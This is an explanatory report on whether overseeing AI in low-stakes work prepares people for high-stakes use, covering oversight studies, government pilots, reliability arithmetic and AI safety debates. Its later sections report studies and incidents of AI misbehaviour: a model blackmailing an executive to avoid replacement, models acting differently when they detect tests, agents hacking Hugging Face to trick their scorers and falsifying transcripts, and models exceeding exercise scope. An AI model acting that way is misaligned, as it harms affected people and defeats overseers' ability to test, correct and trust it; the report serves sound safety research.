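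Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with about 9% for experienced users. So as people gained experience, they approved fewer individual actions in advance but stepped in more often while the agent was working.

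### Better-aimed supervision or growing trust

Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. The company therefore advises against rules requiring people to approve every action.

Beginners seem to oversee inefficiently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, which defeated the purpose of having it. Learning to concentrate on borderline cases is useful, even though the overseer then checks less.

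The less flattering explanation is that users come to trust the agent, or suffer from what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Even they leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

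The 5% figure also probably understates how often beginners step in, because it counts only interruptions and leaves out actions that new users refuse at the approval stage. The experienced group may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who distrust the agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

Fewer interventions can be a good sign too. Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A rise or fall in interventions therefore can't show whether people are supervising well.

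### What data on missed errors would show

Suppose new and experienced users each supervise 1,000 turns, 50 of which contain a serious error. The invented figures below show how the same rise in interruptions could come from better or worse supervision.

| | New users | Experienced users who aim better | Experienced users who only trust more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
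| Serious errors stopped by interrupting | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Serious errors refused at the approval stage | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Serious errors missed | 20 | 10 | 35 |

Anthropic has published the equivalent of the first row. To fill in the others, researchers would have to find out which turns contained errors, including turns that nobody interrupted. They could plant errors or have experts recheck a random sample of finished sessions. They would also need to follow the same users from their first session onwards and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

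Asking users wouldn't be enough to find out how their supervision of AI changes. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe having supervised AI less carefully, but might not notice it as it happened. In the main experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly failing or silently flawed. Because the researchers know where the flaws are in such a design, they can measure missed errors.

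Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, an advantage that many overseers, such as benefits reviewers, lack. But when Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, although a test detects only the faults it was designed to catch. Anthropic accepts that supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

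The study doesn't show whether experienced users are more careful when more is at stake, such as whether a programmer who auto-approves changes to a hobby website reads every line of a change to a payment system. Anthropic estimated the risk of nearly a million actions on a scale of 1 to 10, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But those actions came from other companies' products built on its models, where it can't tell how experienced the users are. It has no comparable breakdown by risk for the Claude Code users whose experience it does know.

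In those products, people appeared to supervise complex work less, with involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. But these tasks differ in complexity, not necessarily in stakes, and a complex task can be harmless. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

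### Knowing the work matters as well as knowing the AI

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at how much users knew about the task instead of how long they had used the agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and an AI model rated each user's expertise from the transcript. The ratings were specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner.

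Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 4% of novices' sessions still ended in success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of experts'. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Across all sessions, most of the improvement in success came between the novice and intermediate levels.

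The ratings are partly circular. Correcting the agent counted as one sign of expertise, so people who recovered well may have earned a high rating by doing so. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code. Still, the result fits Mitchell and colleagues' observation that expert users rely on AI too much just outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar language.

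If the same is true of benefits, an experienced caseworker who has barely used AI may handle its mistakes better than someone who has checked meeting summaries for a year, because the summary reviewer would know the AI system but be new to benefits work. A few months of training in the benefit rules might make up for much of that inexperience, if most of the gain again comes early.

### Practice with feedback

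Few laboratory experiments have directly tested whether practice makes people better overseers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The studies typically had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten told participants the right answer after each case, and none tested what difference this made.

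Berger and colleagues measured synergy, meaning how much better a person and an AI system did together than whichever was better alone. The estimates are in standard deviations:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results than leaving the task to the better partner. People could perhaps learn from feedback which explanations to believe. But only the −0.31 estimate is clearly different from zero, and the studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause of the difference.

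People can learn quickly when they get feedback. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after each round, and within a few rounds they had adjusted their reliance on an AI assistant to match its accuracy. The paper warns that such prompt, clear feedback may be least common in the settings where relying too much on AI is most worrying. Benefit decisions are probably one such setting.

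Practice with a very accurate system may teach people less about judging for themselves. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, argues that people learn mainly from the checks they make, and check less when a system seems reliable. His model estimates how reliable it seems to them like this:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + correct answers seen) ÷ (k + all answers seen)

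Here k is how many answers' worth of weight a person gives to what somebody told them about the system. Suppose a manager warns reviewers that the AI is right only 90% of the time, and they give this as much weight as 20 answers. After 100 correct answers in a row, they will think it is right about 98% of the time:

(20 × 0.9 + 100) ÷ (20 + 100) ≈ 0.98

The warning's effect has largely worn off, so the manager would have to do more than repeat it. Trattner suggests setting tasks that people can't complete by copying the AI's answer. A trainer could show reviewers a benefit decision and four possible changes to the claimant's file, then ask which change would alter the right decision. Reviewers have to apply the rule themselves to answer, however much they trust the AI.

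Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations. Future experiments would need to test whether people who had practised a rule on one subject would use it on another.

### What people carry over to a new task

People's opinion of the AI does carry over. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed for each task. For each output, participants either accepted the AI's answer or acted on their own, and estimated how accurate it was.

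Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If one person's estimate at the end of a task was ten percentage points higher than another's, their first estimate for the next task was three to four points higher. Participants then revised their estimates about half as much as they should have, lowering them by about five points when the errors they saw justified ten.

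By these figures, a reviewer who thinks the AI got 95% of meeting summaries right would start out six to eight points more confident about its benefit decisions than a reviewer who thinks it got 75% right. There would be no good reason for the difference. But the participants switched tasks within a single experiment and kept the same AI system, so the effect could be weaker with a new system or stronger after a year.

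An AI that makes a good first impression can have serious consequences if it then starts to make mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

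| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience with mammograms helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment resembles a very short staged deployment, with a reliable first stage and a less reliable second one. No group saw errors from the start, so we can't tell how much harm the reliable first stage did.

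General training about AI doesn't fully protect people from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave half of them sound advice and the other half advice with serious errors added. About 70% used it. Those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, by 14 percentage points according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them.

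Sometimes experience with AI just leads people to use it more. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had done two tasks with AI became more likely to choose it for easy tasks, although it saved them no time or effort on average. The experience did not make them better at judging when AI was worth using.

### Experiments that change the stakes

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) kept the task the same and changed only the stakes. Fifty-two people learned to diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures made of blocks. They practised with AI suggestions and saw the right answers. Then they diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, and the same 40 again with an AI system that was wrong about 12 of them.

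The low-stakes group heard that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group heard that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%. With AI help, the high-stakes group took longer per diagnosis but were no more accurate, and they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When a person's first answer was right and the AI disagreed, the typical low-stakes participant kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the typical high-stakes participant, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

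People who took longer were more likely to stick to a correct answer at low stakes, but not at high stakes. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the AI, perhaps because this spreads the responsibility.

That would be a problem for a department that expects reviewers to become more careful once people's income is at stake. But the experiment was small, and the stakes may not have felt very different to participants, since the typical participant in each group gave the task the highest possible rating for importance.

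By contrast, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in a set of experiments that people asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers, and that their accuracy improved when advice was available. These participants could choose whether to ask for advice, whereas Johnson's, like most reviewers, saw the AI's suggestion every time. Higher stakes may make people more careful about consulting AI without making them any better at rejecting a wrong answer they have already seen.

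No one in these experiments practised supervising AI at low stakes and then did it at higher stakes. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving one group several weeks of low-stakes review with feedback, a second group the same amount of practice at high stakes, and a third group no practice. All three groups would then review the same high-stakes cases with the same planted errors. Researchers could use the results to calculate a transfer ratio for a change in stakes alone, which nobody has yet measured.

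### Government pilots that stay pilots

Governments have started many low-risk AI projects, and their records might show what happens when departments move on to harder uses, but many departments haven't got that far. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that 58% of the nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI in a European Commission collection were still planned, in development or being piloted.

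The reported share of government AI projects in use depends on how researchers collect the cases. A database for Latin America and the Caribbean puts the share at 70%, but researchers built it from public information, which often leaves out plans and pilots. The European share has also been rising. Even so, the OECD, which has followed AI in government since 2019, thinks more projects should have moved beyond testing by now.

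Lack of skills is the most common obstacle. In a study of 2,000 Australian public servants in 2024, 92% said they had received no training in using AI, and only 16% felt equipped to use it. Departments also struggle to get good data or share it with one another, lack practical guidance, fear the risks and find it hard to show that a project was worth the money. Old computer systems and unclear laws can cause further delays.

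A low-risk stage is supposed to remove some of these obstacles, but a department that runs pilots to build skills can get stuck because it lacks the skills to go further. Hiring contractors may get the project moving, but the OECD warns that relying on them too heavily can erode a government's own abilities. Contractors who check the AI's output during the pilot get the practice and take it with them when the contract ends.

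Departments also learn little from one another. In the UK, a parliamentary committee found "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots". The OECD looked for updates on projects from its earlier reports but generally found few. Without records of what happened after low-risk pilots, nobody can tell whether they prepare governments for high-risk AI.

The OECD's example of a successful small start is Palkeet, which handles finance and staff administration for the Finnish government. Palkeet began with software that automates simple office tasks and then moved on to machine learning. The OECD recommends starting this way because it shows that the technology is useful and brings quick successes. Those are good reasons to start small, but they don't depend on anyone getting better at overseeing AI.

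### A nonprofit that starts again with each tool

It is hard to find a published account of an organisation that moved from low-risk to high-risk AI and recorded which of its methods still worked. Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole, has at least explained how it expands the use of a high-risk tool. The tool transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise, and picks out the important information.

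This is much like the office meeting summaries, but with far higher stakes. If the AI reports that someone admitted using drugs when they had denied it, that person could lose their freedom. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes four phases:

| Phase | Officers using the tool | Meetings per week | Review by Recidiviz's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz present | Up to 20 | All, within two business days |
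| 2 | Up to 5 | Up to 50 | All, with an AI system also checking |
| 3 | Up to 10 | Up to 200 | 10%, including everything flagged |
| 4 | Up to 20 | No limit | A sample, while AI checks everything |

Reviewers grade an output as bad if it could lead to the wrong official response, partial if it has significant mistakes that are only a nuisance, and good if it is broadly accurate. The tool moves to the next phase only when bad and partial outputs are both rare enough, and the limits get stricter with each phase. If errors rise and stay high, the tool goes back a phase.

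If each phase ran at its weekly limit, Recidiviz's staff would read 20 meetings a week in the first phase, 50 in the second and about 20 in the third. The number they don't read would rise from zero in the first phase to about 180 a week in the third. At that point, the tool's safety depends largely on the AI system that checks its output. Recidiviz trains and tests that system using the earlier human reviews.

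Recidiviz repeats this process for every deployment. It reuses its phases, grades and trained reviewers, but starts by reviewing every output, even if an earlier tool has a good record. It also has to work out which errors matter in each setting. A benefits office moving from summaries to benefit decisions could likewise keep its incident forms and its rule for moving back a phase. It could write new definitions of a serious error and have people review every decision at first, however well the summaries had gone.

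Inagaki doesn't give error rates or say how many errors the reviewers missed, so the post describes a careful procedure but doesn't show how well it works. The phases also increase the number of meetings, while the possible harm from each meeting stays the same.

### Measuring how often reviewers are right

An office can avoid guessing how well its reviewers' skill will carry over by measuring their work on the new task. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to use that measurement. Their method, from the company Scale AI, judges the AI system and its reviewers together. The AI's more confident answers go straight through and the rest go to a person:

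reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 benefit decisions. The office accepts 700 without review, of which 95% are right, and reviewers handle the other 300. Their success rate on meeting summaries was 90%, and the office assumes it will be the same for benefits:

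0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935

The office therefore expects 65 wrong decisions. If the reviewers' real success rate on benefits is 70%, reliability is 0.875 and there are 125 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many. The office was right about how good the AI system is, and its estimate is too low only because it assumed the reviewers' skill would carry over.

The office can also calculate the success rate its reviewers need to meet a target. If at least 92% of all decisions have to be right, the reviewers need a success rate of (0.92 − 0.665) ÷ 0.3, or 85%. Chatrath and colleagues call this the break-even rate.

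An office using the method can either measure h or assume it. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it in their own test, which tried 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury soon after a scan. No clinicians reviewed the uncertain cases, so the researchers assumed that a clinician would get 90% of them right. This limited every system to at most 90% reliability, because even the answers the AI systems were most confident about were right less than 90% of the time.

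The assumption about clinicians' accuracy mattered much more for some systems than for others. With a target of 76% reliability, Claude Opus 5 would pass if clinicians were right at least 69% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna would pass only if they were right at least 89% of the time. If clinicians were right 85% of the time, only Claude Opus 5 would pass.

Real reviewers may do much worse than 90%. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that something was wrong with the AI's.

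A catch rate differs from h because some of the cases sent for review are already right. Suppose the AI's answers are right in 60 of every 100 cases it sends to reviewers. If the reviewers leave those alone and fix 44% of the other 40, about 78 end up right. To reach 90, they would have to fix 30 of the 40 errors.

The office needs enough test cases to trust the result. If reviewers get 45 of 50 benefit decisions right, they score 90%, but the office can be 95% confident only that their true rate is above about 80%, which is less than the 85% it needs. If they get 180 of 200 right, the score is the same but the lower limit rises to about 86%, just above the requirement. The test should use the cases that the AI would actually send for review, since these are often harder than the rest.

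Chatrath and colleagues would repeat the whole test if the AI system or the kind of case changed substantially, so a result for meeting summaries would not count towards benefit decisions. The basic formula counts every wrong decision equally, whether the claimant loses £5 or their home, so Chatrath and colleagues allow a separate limit on severe errors. The benefits office could require 92% of decisions to be right and allow no more than one wrongful refusal in every 1,000.

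## What a good record at low stakes says about an AI system at high stakes

In a year of low-stakes use, a department also learns about the AI system itself, such as how often it errs and on what. The value of that record at high stakes depends on how closely the new situation resembles the old one and, with the most capable systems, on whether the system can distinguish the two. Testing the system again before giving it harder work can therefore be worthwhile even if it has handled thousands of cases without trouble.

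### What 10,000 clean uses show

Suppose an AI system has written 10,000 meeting summaries without one serious error. If every summary has the same chance p of containing one, and the errors are independent, the chance of n clean summaries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high p could be before such a run became implausible, and usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

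The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 10,000 summaries, the limit is 0.0003, or one serious error in about 3,300. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no serious errors would happen less than one time in 20.

The true rate may be far below this ceiling, but a department that plans 100,000 similar uses a year can't rule out 30 serious errors a year on this evidence. A single error among the 10,000 summaries would raise the ceiling to about 4.7 in 10,000. The department would need three million clean uses to bring the ceiling down to one in a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the average human driver's rate as one fatal failure per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic, a driverless fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe.

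Treating the summaries as independent is generous. Suppose they come from 50 recurring meetings, 200 from each, with the same people and much the same agenda every time. If the system gets a given meeting's summaries either all right or all wrong, the department has seen only 50 independent cases. The ceiling on the failure rate is then about 6%, 200 times higher than if all the summaries were independent.

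A clean record also depends on someone noticing the errors. If reviewers catch only 44% of them, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the ceiling on the error rate rises to 3 ÷ (10,000 × 0.44), or 6.8 in 10,000. It is higher if hardly anyone reads the summaries, or if staff count near misses as successes. Even careful organisations can overlook a failure for a long time. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that software it used to screen for chemical and biological misuse had a gap for 11 months, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A record from those months could have looked clean because the company wasn't detecting the failures.

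### New uses, new versions and new permissions

The ceiling applies only while the system keeps doing the same kind of work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) starts from a similar model of test results, but requires that testing represent real operation. That condition fails as soon as a department moves its AI system from summaries to benefit decisions.

Some of the old record may still be relevant. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate failure rate for each situation, because one overall rate can mislead. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 meetings involved calculations about money. For those, the ceiling is 3/100, or 3%, whatever happened in the other 9,900. If half of all benefit decisions involve similar calculations, and the rest are as easy as an ordinary meeting, the combined ceiling is about 1.5%:

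0.5 × 0.0003 + 0.5 × 0.03 ≈ 0.015

That is 50 times the department's original figure, and it still rests on the assumption that calculations in meetings are as easy as those in benefit claims.

More summaries won't remove this kind of doubt. Suppose managers are 90% sure that the system is at least as reliable on benefit decisions as on summaries, but see a 10% chance that it gets one benefit decision in 100 seriously wrong. If they treat the ceiling as the error rate for summaries, they should expect about 127 serious errors in 100,000 benefit decisions (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 1,000). With a million clean summaries instead of 10,000, they should still expect just over 100. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the two tasks differ, and only evidence about benefit decisions can reduce it.

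*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates what a driverless car's past driving shows about a new version of the car, or about the same car in a new environment. The assessor first has to state how they believe the failure rate before the change relates to the rate after it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that uses evidence from before a change to assess the vehicle after it, assuming the change was an improvement. A software update may justify that assumption, but a move to harder work doesn't.

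The same paper describes confidence bootstrapping, a method for staged deployment by Bishop and colleagues. The amount of safe operation so far determines how long the next stage can be. By the simple rule, 10,000 clean uses limit the expected number of errors to 0.3 in the next 1,000 uses, but to 30 in the next 100,000. A cautious operator would therefore allow 1,000 more uses and then recalculate. This is a good way to decide how fast to expand one use of one system, but it does not justify starting a different use.

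A new version of the system is easier to deal with, because the department can run both versions on the same material. Suppose the department runs the new version on 1,000 old meetings and finds no important difference from the old version's summaries. The ceiling on the rate of harmful differences is then 3/1,000. Adding the old version's ceiling of 3/10,000 gives 33/10,000, or 0.33%, for the new version. This is 11 times the old ceiling but much better than starting from nothing. However, staff would have to know that the version had changed, and suppliers can update a model without telling every customer.

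New permissions are the easiest change to overlook, because the model and the work may both stay the same. A system that can only write summaries can't send a payment to the wrong person, however badly it malfunctions. If the department then lets it send payments, the department has no record of how the system uses that power, so n is zero for this kind of failure and 3/n sets no upper limit on its rate.

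### The argument that weak AI can't prepare people for strong AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) apply similar reasoning to the most dangerous case, the first AI system able to overpower the people who oversee it.

Developers train an AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this training to produce aims that only partly match the intended ones, a problem that researchers call misalignment. They argue that overseers can notice the mismatch and retrain the system while it is weak. Once it is strong enough to stop them, they can't correct it, and nobody may survive to learn from the mistake. People therefore have to develop their methods on systems whose failures they can survive, and those methods have to work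 the first time they are used on a system strong enough to prevent correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare using a tested AI system at high stakes to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't go and repair it after launch, and space agencies have lost probes to faults that their tests missed. AI could be worse in one respect because, unlike a probe, it may have a reason to behave differently once it is out of reach.

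If a manager counts the till every night, a cashier who would steal only if certain of getting away with it will have the same record as an honest one, even after ten years. Similarly, 10,000 uses of a weak AI system without misbehavior don't show whether it would overpower people if it could, because it couldn't have done so in any of them.

### Whether people will get enough warning

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn useful things before it by deliberately producing failures in weaker systems, studying them and finding out which remedies work. He also expected AI either to speed up research enormously or to do harm in more ordinary ways before any system could overpower humanity with exotic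 technology.

Clara Collier made a related objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She thought the argument relied on a sudden leap in capability that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defended. If progress is gradual, researchers can study systems almost as capable as the first dangerous one. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need a leap, since even gradual progress eventually produces a system that could win.

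Gradual progress helps only if it is slow compared with how fast people learn. A developer that needs a year to understand how a model fails gets little benefit from a smooth trend if it releases a much more capable model every four months. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, refers to an apparent acceleration in AI progress and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

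Dangerous tendencies also have to become visible while people can still correct them. The events of 2026 support Christiano on this point. AI agents broke rules in several serious incidents, people noticed, and Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic say they slowed some of their training to improve safety. But people can only learn from failures they see, and a more capable system with the same tendencies may be better at hiding its misbehaviour.

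The remedies then have to keep working on stronger systems. Developers often check a remedy by running alignment tests on the retrained model, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on the tests. A department would have the same problem if it trained an AI system on the errors its reviewers had caught, then judged it by how many they caught the next year. If they caught fewer, the system might be making fewer errors, or it might be making errors that are harder to spot.

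Christiano's distinction still holds. Weaker systems can teach people a great deal about how AI fails, as the past year has shown. But his reply leaves the last step open, as he acknowledged. The obvious way to close some of the gap is to give a model what looks like a real chance to escape control or do serious harm, and see what it does. The manager could do the same with the cashier by pretending to leave the till uncounted, but this works only if the cashier doesn't realise it is a test.

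### Models that can tell a test from real use

AI models are already fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. They asked models how likely each one was to be a test, and measured how well the answers separated the two groups. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations. The models tested are now more than a year older than the best available, so 0.83 is probably out of date.

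Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of email at a fictional company, where it found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They prompted the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

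If those figures held more widely, tests could badly understate the danger. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a developer's tests. The developer would see blackmail in about 11% of runs:

0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 11.4%

The real rate would be 55%, nearly five times higher. But the researchers didn't assign the model's beliefs at random, so something else about a run, such as how seriously the model took the story, could have affected both what it believed and what it did. The scenario was also contrived, with few good alternatives to blackmail, so 55% doesn't predict what Claude would do in an office.

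In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that it was in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became less common if it included the belief that this was a test and more common if it didn't. So some of the improvement came from recognising tests, and the model may have improved less in real use than the fall to 0.4% suggests.

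Newer models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card, its report on the model's safety tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with such recognition. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common.

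METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has since raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR worried that the model's ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence from them. Weeks of public use without a major incident raised METR's confidence. This evidence comes from real use, so a model's skill at recognising tests doesn't weaken it. But ordinary customers rarely give a model an opportunity to sabotage anything important, so only a small fraction of uses are relevant.

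The same problem can arise in low-stakes work even when no one is testing the model. A model that can tell a test from real use can probably also tell a newsletter from a payment system. If it behaves differently when the work matters, a department that uses it for a newsletter will learn only how it behaves on newsletters. These experiments don't show that current models do this with routine office work, but they do show that developers can't assume a model's behaviour is independent of what it infers about its situation. The 3/n rule depends on that assumption.

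### When a test has real victims

A model, or the people running it, can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where people share AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

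Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI did not know were impossible. They began looking for ways to trick the software that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that software worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned task.

This exercise was nominally low-stakes, since nobody was relying on the agents' answers and a wrong one would have done no harm. But the stakes also depend on what an AI system can access, not only on what people use it for. A department that classes a pilot as low-risk because the system only summarises meetings should also check whether it can open the payroll files.

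The incident also undermines the assumption that failures are independent. Agents shared what they had discovered, took on tasks for one another and did things that none could have done alone. Testing one agent 10,000 times would provide no evidence about failures that need hundreds of agents working together. Similarly, a department that has used one AI assistant safely for a year has no evidence about failures that could arise only once it connects that assistant to 50 others.

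Even the records were unreliable, because some agents learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Their investigation was also limited, since they spent six days at OpenAI, didn't have every message, and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

Other tests that year also affected outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the model's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true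 rate could be from about 10% to 36%. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into real systems without authorisation. The people running the tests had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, so the overseers were wrong about the stakes as well. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as serious.

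An AI system's safety record should count only the occasions when the failure was possible. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that rate is misleading because only 9.2 million of the transcripts contained enough signs of internet access for the first stage of the search to flag them, and a model with no connection can't break into anything. The rate also isn't directly comparable to the 9 in 43, which covers different models and events of different severity.

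### METR's doubts about Anthropic's low-risk rating

Anthropic has to make this kind of judgement about its own models. Its August 2026 risk report covers the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe in high-stakes settings, including the company's own research. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that its alignment tests are evidence against severe misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either would weaken the evidence from earlier models.

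In METR's October opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

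The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed.

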